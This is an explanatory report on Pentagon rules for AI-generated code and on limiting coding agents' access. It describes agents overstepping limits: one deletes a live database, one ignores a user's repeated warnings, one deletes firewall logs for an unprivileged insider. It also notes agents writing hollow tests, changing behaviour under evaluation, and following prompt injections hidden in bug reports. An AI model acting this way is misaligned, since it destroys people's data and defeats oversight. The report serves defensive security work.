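All the agent incidents here come from private companies, but that is weak evidence that government agents have done better. The public knows about Replit and PocketOS because the people who lost data wrote about it on X, and about Kiro because people with inside knowledge talked to reporters. Government and contractor staff have less freedom to do either, and if an incident happened on a classified network, publishing the details could be a crime.

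Even damage that isn't classified can take months to become public. Opexus lost dozens of government databases in February 2025, and Bloomberg first reported the deletions that May. In an analysis, one affected federal agency criticized Opexus for not telling its customers the full extent of the security lapse. Reporting duties may not solve these problems, because the Pentagon's software instruction only recommends incident-reporting terms for subscription software, and a report to the agency need not be made public.

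An agency could also mistake an agent's deletion for the developer's, since the log may record both under one account, and never count it as an AI incident. The absence of public reports is very weak evidence that internal military systems have had no incidents, because the only people likely to notice one can't talk about it. It is slightly stronger evidence for unclassified services that the public uses directly, because people notice when their records requests vanish.

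## What do Pentagon rules require when AI writes code?

The Pentagon's main binding rules on AI-written code are in paragraph 3.6 of DoW Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, and take up less than three pages. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on August 31, 2026, and it took effect on September 8. A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Beyond that, the Pentagon's components (the military departments, defence agencies and other organizations inside it) have a lot of discretion, and nothing in the paragraph deals specifically with what an agent may do while it runs.

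### What the instruction covers

The instruction applies to almost all DoW software, whatever its cost. It covers firmware, business systems, commercial cloud services and national security systems. It also covers special access programs, the department's most tightly restricted classified work, which also have their own guidance.

The exclusion for early research and prototype software covers work funded from four budget categories: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development, and advanced component development and prototypes. Because the exclusion depends on the funding source, two teams could use the same agent for similar work and only one would have to follow paragraph 3.6.

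DoW provides no way to bring this software into compliance once it enters acquisition or operational use and the exclusion ends. Suppose a prototype team accepts an agent's code for two years before the military adopts the program. Paragraph 3.6 calls for review before code joins the codebase, which is no longer possible for this code. Reviewers can still read it, but people may have forgotten which models wrote it.

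The instruction binds the department's components. It covers software that a company develops on the department's behalf, but it is not a contract clause, so a contractor will normally have to follow paragraph 3.6 only if a component writes the duties into the contract.

### One agent, two changes

A developer on a team that maintains an internal personnel website might ask an agent to make the login module lock an account after five failed attempts. Separately, the developer might ask it to rewrite the help page that explains how to unlock an account.

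The developer and the team remain accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of both changes, and can't blame the agent if the lock doesn't work. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) reads the instruction as suggesting that personnel "could be on the hook if things go badly". But DoW sets no penalty and does not divide responsibility between the person who gave the agent its task, the person who approved the result and the rest of the team.

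DoW also classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". Programmers normally use this kind of phrase for data from outside a program, such as text typed into a web form, which the program must check before using. The team should therefore treat the agent's code like a submission from an unknown contributor, even if the agent has done well before and reports that all its tests passed.

The approval requirements differ for the two changes. Each component must set up a "risk-based review", and at minimum a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". The account lock controls who gets into the system, so it is security-critical on any sensible reading. The component could let automated checks approve the change to the help page.

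However, if the agent added a script from an outside website to a help page, that script might be able to steal a user's session. The rule refers to functionality, not files, so the team should classify each change by what it does.

Under paragraph 3.6, the developer who gave the agent the task could apparently approve the login change alone, unless the component or the team has a stricter rule. This is a weakness, because someone who has just described what the code should do is likely to read it with that description in mind.

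### Review and testing

Pentagon rules require all code that AI suggests or generates to go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code written by hand. For many teams, the simplest way to comply is to keep their existing process. Kurt Jarvis of the Air Force Sustainment Center, quoted in GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, compared AI to a new intern and said, "I have not changed the quality that I have in my pipeline gates."

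This duty can bring back human review for the help page. If a colleague reads every change a person makes to the website, a colleague should read the agent's changes too. But if staff normally publish help pages without review, the agent's version can probably go out the same way. The protection depends on how carefully the team reviewed changes before it had an agent, and the word "similar" leaves the team some room to review less.

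Paragraph 3.6 also requires reviewers to check AI-written code for security vulnerabilities, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, possible intellectual property infringement and licence obligations, and to confirm that security controls work properly, before the code joins the codebase. Few teams check their own developers' code for all of these, so AI code may well face a stricter review than human code.

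DoW does not specify whether a person or a tool must perform this review. An automated scanner can find known vulnerabilities, but it may miss a flaw in the design. With the new account lock, for example, anyone who knows a colleague's username could lock them out by entering five wrong passwords. The rules seem to let tools review non-critical code, since the separate minimum for critical functions would otherwise be pointless. A strict reader could still argue that only a person can look for "logical errors", so a person must review all AI code.

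The rule also covers automated tests, which is useful because agents often write the tests for their own code. For the login module, the agent might write a test that checks only whether the "account locked" message appears, and the module would pass even if the account stayed open. A reviewer who reads the module but doesn't check the test could easily miss this.

The instruction also requires software teams to plan for periodic cybersecurity tests by independent government testers, even when they use automated checks. Adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers, must cover the code repository and the pipeline as well as the running program.

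### Authorized tools and trained developers

The same rules on tools apply to the login module and the help page. For the department's proprietary software, components may use only AI services that the Pentagon has formally authorized, so a developer who used a personal chatbot account for either change would probably break the rules. The reason, according to Code.mil's guidance on code generation, is that ungoverned use can bypass security gates, let unvetted code spread and obscure who is accountable. Separate rules, discussed in a later section, limit which services may receive non-public code.

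The vendor must also have developed the service using the security requirements in the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which covers AI systems from acquisition to disposal. The instruction makes the guide's recommendations a condition of use. A commercial vendor may have built its agent without consulting the guide, which makes the condition hard to apply literally. Authorizing officials will presumably accept evidence that the finished product meets the requirements.

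The rule that designated officials must be able to audit these services lacks detail. An auditor looking into the login change would want the developer's request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the approver's name. Paragraph 3.6 does not list any of these records or say how long to keep them. Elsewhere in the instruction, DoW assigns U.S. Cyber Command to specify which event logs components must provide from cloud services, platforms and pipelines, so Cyber Command may eventually provide a fuller list.

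Components must also assess the risks of each "AI-enabled capability", set measurable benchmarks for it, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. The glossary does not define this term. It clearly covers AI inside a finished product, and could also cover an agent that a team installs in its pipeline. If it does cover such agents, the website team would have to define good performance before turning the agent on, perhaps by setting a limit on the share of its changes that reviewers send back.

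The training duty is the least strictly defined. "Appropriate members" of development teams must learn the principles of paragraph 3.6, the vulnerabilities that AI commonly introduces, how to write prompts that produce secure code, and the risks of copying protected or licensed material. The developer on the website team should therefore know that a model may write a login check that looks correct but is faulty. DoW sets no course length, test or deadline, and its list of topics omits supervising an agent that runs commands.

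Cybersecurity staff may get more AI training. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reported on plans for that workforce in November. Paragraph 3.6 concerns development teams, which only partly overlap with cybersecurity staff.

### The record of models and the AI bill of materials

Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and "significant datasets" they used to generate or test software. The record becomes part of the evidence that accompanies the software, much like a software bill of materials. For the login change, it might list the model's name and version, along with the fake accounts the team used to test the lock. If researchers later found that this version tends to write faulty login code, officials could search for every program whose record lists it.

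Finding the faulty code inside those programs could be harder. The duty applies to a software effort as a whole, and DoW does not ask for an entry for each change. The record might show that a model worked on the website but not whether it wrote the account lock or the help page. In its cancelled February call for coding tools, the Pentagon had asked for built-in marking of AI-generated code, which would have helped identify the parts a model wrote.

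In guidance written before the final text, Code.mil told teams to expect a fuller document. The guidance describes a draft instruction, 8430.AA, that introduced an "AI bill of materials" covering models, training data and "behavioral definitions", which are the files that set an agent's role, limits and rules for handling data. Code.mil expected the requirement to extend to AI-generated tests, configurations and documentation.

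The idea goes back at least to 2023. According to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023), the Army was then considering whether to make companies disclose where their algorithms came from, so that it would know what was inside the AI it bought. The draft applied the same idea to AI that helps build other software.

The final instruction requires record-keeping but does not use the term "AI bill of materials". Code.mil also plans its own guide, the *AI Development Tool Supply Chain Transparency Guide*, which would go further than either. So far the guide is an outline marked "coming soon".

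| Item | Final instruction | Draft, as Code.mil describes it | Planned Code.mil guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Models and versions | Models | Versions, updates and limitations |
| Data | "Significant datasets" used to generate or test software | Training data | Training data sources |
| Agent's behaviour files | Not listed | Included | Tool configuration and prompt templates |
| Logs of the tool's use | Not in the record; separate audit duty | Not mentioned | Included |

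Code.mil describes the draft briefly and cites it under a different title, *Software Bill of Materials and AI Bill of Materials*. Officials may have narrowed the duty on purpose or may be keeping the details for another document.

Leaving out training data is understandable, since vendors of commercial models seldom publish theirs in full and teams can't record what they haven't seen. Leaving out the behaviour files matters more. Suppose the website team's file included an instruction never to edit the code that stores passwords, and somebody deleted that line a week before a faulty change. The model and version would be the same before and after, so the required record would not show that the instruction had been removed. Teams that follow Code.mil's advice to keep these files under version control could still recover the old file.

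### What the components decide

The instruction does not define "security- or safety-critical functionality", the most important phrase in paragraph 3.6, so each component has to decide what it covers. A login module is easy to classify, but a script that builds the program is harder, as is a shared library that the login module calls.

There is a reasonable case for letting teams decide which changes are critical, since Pentagon software ranges from weapons to office websites and the people who run a system usually know best which parts of it are dangerous. But the rest of the instruction gives them a motive to classify few changes as critical, because it tells them to automate testing, scanning and deployment as much as practical and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. DoW makes AI-based automation subject to paragraph 3.6, so a team can't cite speed as a reason to skip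 a required approval. A team can still avoid the approval requirement by deciding that a change isn't critical.

Code reuse adds to the risk. DoW wants its components to share code by default and tells authorizing officials to accept standard security evidence from one another rather than repeat assessments. One component might treat a module as routine and accept an AI-generated change without human approval. Another might then use the same module to control access to something far more sensitive. The shared evidence has to describe remaining risks, but paragraph 3.6 doesn't require it to include whether a person approved each AI-generated change.

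Code.mil recommends escalating code-completion suggestions that touch authentication, encryption or mission-critical paths, and updates to third-party software that affect a security library or create a licence conflict. These are only recommendations, but a Pentagon component could easily adopt them as its definition.

Paragraph 3.6 mostly concerns code that a model produces and never uses the word "agent", so it is unclear how the paragraph applies to an agent's other actions. In the PocketOS case, the damage came from a deletion command sent to a hosting company and required no change to code. An official might argue that wiping a live database is a change to critical functionality, but a developer could reply that the software was untouched. Paragraph 3.6 has no specific rule on which credentials an agent may hold, which commands it may run or how much it may do without a person.

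More general duties fill part of this gap. Components must authorize, monitor and protect their pipelines. They must also test their software against requirements that include least privilege and a way to roll back or recover. These requirements arguably apply to agents too, since agents are software that the department acquires. But a developer who starts a compliant agent can still give it far too much access. Code.mil does give specific advice on access and autonomy, which the next section covers.

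### Exceptions and follow-up since September

A component can request an exception to any part of the instruction through an online portal. The paragraph on exceptions does not specify which official decides, what test a request must meet or how long an exception lasts, but it refers components to a procedure document on the portal. It makes no special provision for AI, so a component could apparently ask to drop human approval for critical functions through the same process as any other exception. DoW does not require components to publish their exceptions, so outsiders may never learn how common they are.

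Public follow-up has been limited. The U.S. Air Force's *Community of Practice* page lists a September session at which three members of the chief information officer's staff presented the instruction to software and security practitioners, while the October session covered a testing organization's tools. Early press coverage by Harper and by Vance (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software*, mostly summarized the requirements and quoted no outside critics.

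No component is known to have issued its own rules for carrying out paragraph 3.6. Component heads must provide direction and resources for the instruction, but it sets no deadline for them to do so. The under secretary for research and engineering must also establish guidance on building AI into software. Until those rules and that guidance appear, a team may have to decide for itself whether a person needs to read its help page.

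Compliance may be uneven. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials acknowledged that these projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. A binding instruction may well get more attention than guidelines. But the components define the key term in paragraph 3.6, keep the records and choose whom to train, so it would probably take an outside audit to find out whether they comply with the instruction.

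## What should an agent be allowed to touch?

A coding agent should have only the access its current task needs, and only while the task lasts. Something outside the agent should enforce both limits. NIST, the Pentagon's software guidance site and the cybersecurity agencies of five countries give some version of this advice, but little of it is binding. The Pentagon's September instruction has no specific rule on agents' credentials.

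### Whose account the agent uses

An agent that runs under its user's account has all the user's rights and appears in the logs under the user's name. To prevent this, NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

A separate account also lets an administrator give the agent fewer rights than its user has. A senior developer might be able to merge code and query the live database, while the agent's account can do neither. If the agent misbehaves, the administrator can disable its account without locking out the developer.

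Much of the technology for this already exists. Booth and colleagues list standards that their proposed project might apply to agents. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM automates the creation and removal of accounts.

Separate accounts can weaken code review, though. Many teams bar authors from approving their own merge requests. If the repository lists the agent's account as the author, the developer who gave the agent its task may count as an independent reviewer and approve the change alone. A team that wants two people involved should treat that developer as the author.

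### What the agent may do, and for how long

An administrator can give an agent separate permissions to read files, write files and run commands. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of overly broad write access. A company lets an agent write anywhere on the company's devices so that the agent can install patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

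Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The company could have prevented it by letting the agent write only to the folders that hold software, or by checking the insider's rights as well as the agent's. Those checks should happen at every action, because if they happen only when the agent starts, an attacker who later takes over one of its tools can exploit the old approval.

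Credentials also need a time limit. Teams often give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get the agents working. NIST notes that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A short-lived credential expires when the task ends. Some systems can also tie a token to a second secret that only the intended program holds, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

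But token expiry mostly protects against theft. At PocketOS the agent's deletion took nine seconds, so a ten-minute token would have allowed as much harm as a one-year token. Narrowing what the token can do is more useful against an agent's own mistakes.

### Isolation, logs and recovery

An agent may also find access that nobody meant to give it. NIST warns that even a tightly limited agent may pick up forgotten credentials or exploit a vulnerability while pursuing its goal. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, recommends running coding agents in a sandbox, such as a container or a temporary cloud workspace, and blocking access to the developer's keys and cloud settings. Because an agent reads the disk directly, it can find a password file even if developers have kept that file out of the code repository.

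The sandbox should limit network access too. An agent that can reach any website can send code there or download something harmful, either by mistake or because an attacker tricked it. A common solution is to allow only a short list of addresses. For most commercial agents, that list has to include the service that runs the model.

Investigators need a reliable log if something goes wrong. Code.mil advises teams that run several agents together to record the original objective, the agent that gave each instruction, and the tool or resource involved. The agent's account should not be able to edit or delete these records, as the firewall example shows. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

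Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done. A team can usually discard a branch or reverse a merged change quickly, but restoring a deleted database takes a backup that the agent could not also delete. Nobody can recall data that has left the network. The joint guidance puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by TinyFish, an AI company. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions. A team could apply both points by listing what its agent can do and requiring approval for the actions that are hardest to reverse.

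### Prompt injection and written instructions

A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish commands from the rest. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. OWASP lists bug reports, review comments, documentation, error messages, changelogs and web pages among the possible hiding places. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that an attacker reported, the report might also contain instructions to weaken a login check or copy a password to an outside server. The attacker can do this without an account on the system by getting text to an agent that has one.

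Coding agents also read instruction files at the start of each session. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* gives a sample file with an "Off limits" list, which tells the agent not to change the pipeline's configuration without checking with the team. The list is useful while the agent behaves normally, but the model may misread it, ignore it as Replit's agent ignored eleven warnings from its user, or follow a conflicting instruction that an attacker planted. If the repository or operating system blocks the change instead, the protection doesn't depend on what the model concludes.

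Anyone who can edit an instruction file can influence every later session. Code.mil therefore tells teams to treat these files as security artifacts by restricting who can write to them, checking where a file came from when the agent loads it, and monitoring the agent for unusual behaviour. OWASP says an agent should not be able to change its own instruction file without a developer's approval.

Code.mil also recommends mandatory rules that name the exact pattern to remove, because requests such as "try not to include sensitive information" tend to fail. Teams should test each rule with fake sensitive data before relying on it. For further protection, Code.mil recommends having a second agent, the "Validator", check the first one's output, followed by automated scans in the pipeline.

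These checks apply to what the agent produces. If the agent sent a deletion command to a live database, the command would take effect before the Validator or the scanner ran. Code.mil separately recommends least privilege for agents with access to repositories, pipelines or live systems, which would do more to prevent an accident like the one at PocketOS. Even with least privilege, an agent that is allowed to edit code can write a vulnerability into it, and only testing or review will catch that.

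### The Pentagon's autonomy levels

Code.mil's scale for how much an agent may do alone comes from its AI4SDLC Working Group. (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle.) The scale has six levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Suggest | Give advice, without editing files or running commands | Reads the advice and decides |
| 1: Draft artifacts | Draft text, code, plans or checklists | Reviews the draft and makes the changes by hand |
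| 2: Propose changes | Produce a proposed code change and a test plan | Approves or rejects the proposal, and applies it |
| 3: Bounded execution | Run commands in a defined, isolated environment | Monitors the run, reviews the results and can roll them back |
| 4: Create merge request | Open a merge request with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews the request and decides whether to merge |
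| 5: Autonomous merge or deploy | Merge or deploy without a person's approval | Monitors and handles exceptions |

A team assigns a level to each task, so the level can change several times in one session. Code.mil recommends level 1 or 2 for general use. It advises against level 5 in most environments and would require formal governance and executive authorization for it.

Teams working above IL2 should start at level 0 or 1, where the agent cannot change files, and stay there until they have set up their controls and tested them on their own kinds of data. This applies to much military software, because controlled unclassified information needs at least IL4.

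Code.mil also suggests level 1 or 2 for searching for security vulnerabilities, level 3 for running automated tests and level 4 for routine library updates. For deployment to a live system, it suggests level 4 "at most", so an agent can prepare the deployment but a person has to authorize it.

The rule against merging at level 4 is especially important because a merge can start an automatic deployment. But somebody has to configure the repository to match the chosen level. An agent using the account of a developer with merge rights can merge its own work even if the team has set the task at level 4.

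The levels do not limit what an agent reads. An agent at level 0 cannot edit anything, but it may still send large parts of a repository to a model to give advice. Code.mil covers this with separate data rules. For example, AI output should not interact with controlled or classified information until the team has validated its safeguards for that type of data.

All of this is guidance, and the working group is still revising it. The group is considering restructuring the six levels to suit agents' background work and to match similar schemes in industry, but regards the current version as suitable for use in the meantime. A team can ignore the levels without breaking Pentagon policy, unless its component or contract has adopted them.

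### An example: updating a library at IL5

Suppose a logistics application at IL5 tracks spare parts and reads spreadsheets with an open-source library. A new version of the library fixes a fault, and the team wants an agent to install it. Code.mil puts a routine update at level 4 but advises teams at IL5 to start at level 0 or 1, so the team would start by having the agent draft the change for a developer to apply. The table shows what the team might reasonably allow once it has tested its controls and moved this one task to level 4.

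| Access or credential | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account, linked to the developer who set the task | Grant until the task ends | Logs can separate the agent's actions from the developer's |
| Developer's password and keys | Refuse | They would give the agent all the developer's rights |
| Model service approved for this data | Grant | The agent needs a model, and the model will receive controlled code |
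| Read this application's repository | Grant | The agent has to find where the code uses the library |
| Read other repositories | Refuse | The update does not need them |
| Write to a new branch | Grant | The team can discard a bad branch |
| Edit pipeline settings or instruction files | Refuse | A change there could widen the agent's own access |
| Download from the internal store of approved packages | Grant, read-only | The agent gets the library from a source the team has checked |
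| Open internet | Refuse | The agent could leak code or download something harmful |
| Build and test in a throwaway container with invented data | Grant | The agent can check its work without touching real records |
| Live logistics database | Refuse | The tests do not need real shipments |
| Open a merge request | Grant | Level 4 allows it |
| Approve or merge the request | Refuse | Level 4 leaves this to a person |
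| Deployment and signing keys | Refuse | The pipeline deploys the update after a person approves it |
| Edit or delete logs | Refuse | Investigators need a record the agent cannot change |

A team that withholds deployment keys from an agent can easily expose them to its code by accident. Opening a merge request often starts pipeline jobs that run the new code before anybody has reviewed it. If those jobs hold the deployment keys, the code can use them even though the agent's account can't. The pipeline should run unmerged code without any secrets.

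The container should hold no secrets either, because packages can run their own scripts during installation, and a malicious one would have whatever access the agent has. OWASP also warns that AI coding tools sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers register those names and wait for somebody to install them. Its remedies include a list of approved packages and a minimum age for new ones. Applying the age rule to new versions too would delay urgent security fixes, so someone would need the authority to waive it.

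The library's release notes could contain a prompt injection. The agent may need to read them to find out what changed, and an offline copy would still contain any hidden instruction. But an agent with the permissions in the table could do little damage by following it. It could spoil the branch or write a misleading merge request, and a careful reviewer could reject either.

When DoW components judge whether any outside library is suitable, the department requires them to consider its source, support, dependencies and integrity protections, its developer's security practices, and the risk of foreign influence. The agent could collect this evidence, but a person should weigh it.

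Once merged and deployed, the library runs with the application's own access, including access to the live database. Limits on the agent no longer help at that point, so the decision to merge deserves the most care.

### What the Pentagon and NIST have published

The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity tailoring guide matches threats at each stage of an AI system's life to security controls, relying heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Each program chooses the controls that suit its system and documents any departures in its security plan, so that the authorizing official can take them into account. The guide is not retroactive, but the Pentagon says organizations should apply it in their annual reviews.

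The guide leaves out zero trust, an approach in which a system does not trust a user or program merely because it is already on the network. DoD reasons that zero trust helps secure data whether or not AI is involved. This is true, but agents need repeated permission checks more than most software does. Program offices will have to work out for themselves how to apply zero trust to agents.

In its work on agents, NIST has so far described the problems in more detail than the solutions. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reported over 600 formal responses to the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practice guide, but the project is still at the comment stage.

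A second project may be more directly useful to authorizing officials. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans to select controls for particular kinds of AI from the federal government's main catalogue of security controls. NIST intends to publish one set for single agents and another for systems of several agents. By early December it had posted neither, only an outline for predictive AI. The Pentagon has adopted the same catalogue, so it could probably use the agent controls without much adaptation. ("Super Intelligence" is only a change of label here. An executive order of September 29 told agencies to use it in place of "Artificial Intelligence".)

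### Models as insider risks

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes a broader argument for controls outside the model in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He argues that because engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to specific code, as they can with ordinary software, companies should treat models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. Companies already know how to manage that risk in people, by establishing identity, limiting privileges and recording activity. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November and called for every agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

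Nadella's essay bases its technical argument on a security principle that dates back to the 1970s. Whatever enforces a program's permissions should be out of that program's reach, so that the program can neither get around it nor change it. Nadella wants companies to see a model's written reasoning, but does not consider it reliable enough to depend on. Companies can use one model to check another, but if nobody understands either model, they may only be adding a second black box. Nadella also wants tamper-proof records, prompt disclosure of failures, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model mid-task.

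This advice suits Microsoft's business, since it sells identity and security products, but NIST and the allied agencies, which sell no products, recommend much the same.

The comparison with employees has two limits. Most people are restrained partly by the fear of dismissal or prosecution, and it is unclear what would restrain a model in the same way. An organization may also run hundreds of copies of the same model, which could all make the same mistake on the same day. To address the second problem, Nadella says that no important outcome should depend on one model and no model should verify its own work. By that standard, Code.mil's Validator should run on a different model from the agent it checks.

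### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Strict limits remove much of the benefit of a coding agent. At level 0 or 1 an agent can't run tests, so it can't find out that its code is broken and try again. The developer has to paste in each draft, run it and report the errors, which is much like using a chatbot.

Open-ended tasks are harder still, because a team that can't predict what an agent will need has to either grant too much access at the start or let the agent keep asking for more. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, and compares this to attacks in which hackers send login prompts until the victim approves one. Limits that are too tight could also make the Pentagon's systems less safe, because frustrated developers might switch to unapproved tools that it doesn't control.

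A team can widen an agent's autonomy one task at a time. Code.mil advises teams to pick a single workflow, such as generating tests, and to measure code quality, review time and defects before expanding the agent's role. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants autonomy to increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature", according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. The logistics team might let its agent work at level 4 on routine library updates but keep it at level 1 on code that controls who can log in.

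A good sandbox also eases the trade-off. In a throwaway container with no secrets or live data, the agent can run hundreds of commands without asking, because the worst it can do is ruin the container. The team then needs to control only what enters and leaves. NIST also mentions reducing the number of approval requests with "flight plans", which let a person approve an agent's planned actions in advance.

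The Australian Signals Directorate and its allied partners would not go this far yet. They say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, their guidance would rule out the library update in the example, because controlled code at IL5 is hard to describe as non-sensitive. One of the partners is the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, so an authorizing official can find Pentagon advice both for and against this kind of use.

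It is also hard to tell when an agent is ready for more autonomy. If it completes 300 library updates without a harmful action, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1 in 100 updates, at the 95% confidence level. A new version of the model may behave differently, and the agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Code.mil's *AI Autonomy Implementation Guide* also tells teams to watch for "trust drift", in which they become too trusting or too sceptical of the AI's output.

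A clean record is a good reason to give an agent more access to systems the team can easily restore, such as a test environment, but a much weaker reason to give it access to a live database. One bad command there could do harm that outweighs the benefit of all the successful updates.

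## Is agent-written code sound, and can people review it all?

Agents' routine changes seem to introduce about as many bugs as people's do, but agents often write insecure code when a task carries a security risk that nobody mentions. A few agents can also open more merge requests than a team can properly review. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-source and commercial projects. If comparable measurements of agent-written defence code exist, they are not public.

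### Do the tools save time?

The best evidence on government developers comes from a trial of an older kind of tool. More than 50 British public bodies tried GitHub Copilot and Gemini Code Assist between November 2024 and February 2025. Participants saved an average of 56 minutes per working day, including 24 minutes on creating code or analysis and 21 on reviewing it, according to the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025). The tools mainly suggested code and answered questions, so the result may not apply to agents that run commands.

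The 56 minutes are the users' own estimate. The survey received 424 responses, and respondents chose a figure between 0 and 120 minutes. The Government Digital Service warns that optimism and overlapping answers may have inflated the total. Users accepted 15.8% of the lines Copilot suggested, and only 39% reported committing suggested code to a project. The trial ran over Christmas and did not measure code quality.

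A randomized trial by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had a much less favourable result. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

A follow-up that began in August 2025 no longer found that slowdown. Ten of the original developers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and 47 new participants about 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The real speedup was therefore probably larger.

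METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early this year. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. But developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points, so these estimates may be too high as well.

In a more recent Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated that engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise. The estimate is based on a comparison with colleagues who never used either tool. The authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

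A stronger model may not add much to that gain. In June 2026 a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked 297 of these users on GitHub. The share of pull requests (GitHub's term for merge requests) merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These developers were already merging more than 90% of their requests, so the share had little room to rise. Still, an agency that pays extra for the newest model should check whether its own developers finish more work.

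Extra code can also get stuck before it reaches users. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, CircleCI, which sells automated build and test services, analyzed 28 million runs and found that throughput rose 59%. But on the median team's main branch, throughput fell 7%, and the share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. These are a vendor's figures, and AI may not be the only cause.

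DORA is Google's research program on software delivery. *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that by the time of DORA's 2024 survey, organizations' delivery speed and stability were getting worse, even though most people expected AI to make individuals more productive. According to Code.mil's summary of the 2025 edition, quality depends on how teams design their oversight, not on how much AI they adopt. This is a correlation, and well-run teams may be better at both oversight and quality.

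No single number is likely to settle the question. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the research and counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using five. It concludes that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple, universal claim.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Agents compare fairly well with people on ordinary bugs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular open-source Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce a bug, or slightly less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

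The data end in November 2025, so newer agents may do better. But the comparison favours the agents, because they mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks and the projects had already rejected nearly a quarter of their requests. A similar bug rate on easier work does not mean that an agent can take over the harder work.

Security is a bigger worry. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 programming tasks built around 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure. The agents produced working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. For example, a document importer might open every normal archive correctly but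 let a specially made one write files outside the importer's folder.

The researchers chose places where a programmer had already made a security mistake, and favoured the hardest cases, so their result does not mean that three quarters of agent-written code is insecure. The rate seems to be much lower in everyday work. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at agents' "silent" merge requests, which attract no discussion, and found that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. However, that figure would include a request that fixed one flaw and added another.

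The flaws that agents do introduce tend to be familiar. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 675 security-related requests and found the same few weaknesses recurring, including injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as a command, and path traversal, the fault in the document importer. This is mildly reassuring because reviewers and scanners already look for these weaknesses.

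Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 known memory-safety bugs (flaws that let a program misuse the computer's memory) from real C and C++ projects. They removed the code around each bug and asked agents to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of each task and insecure in the other.

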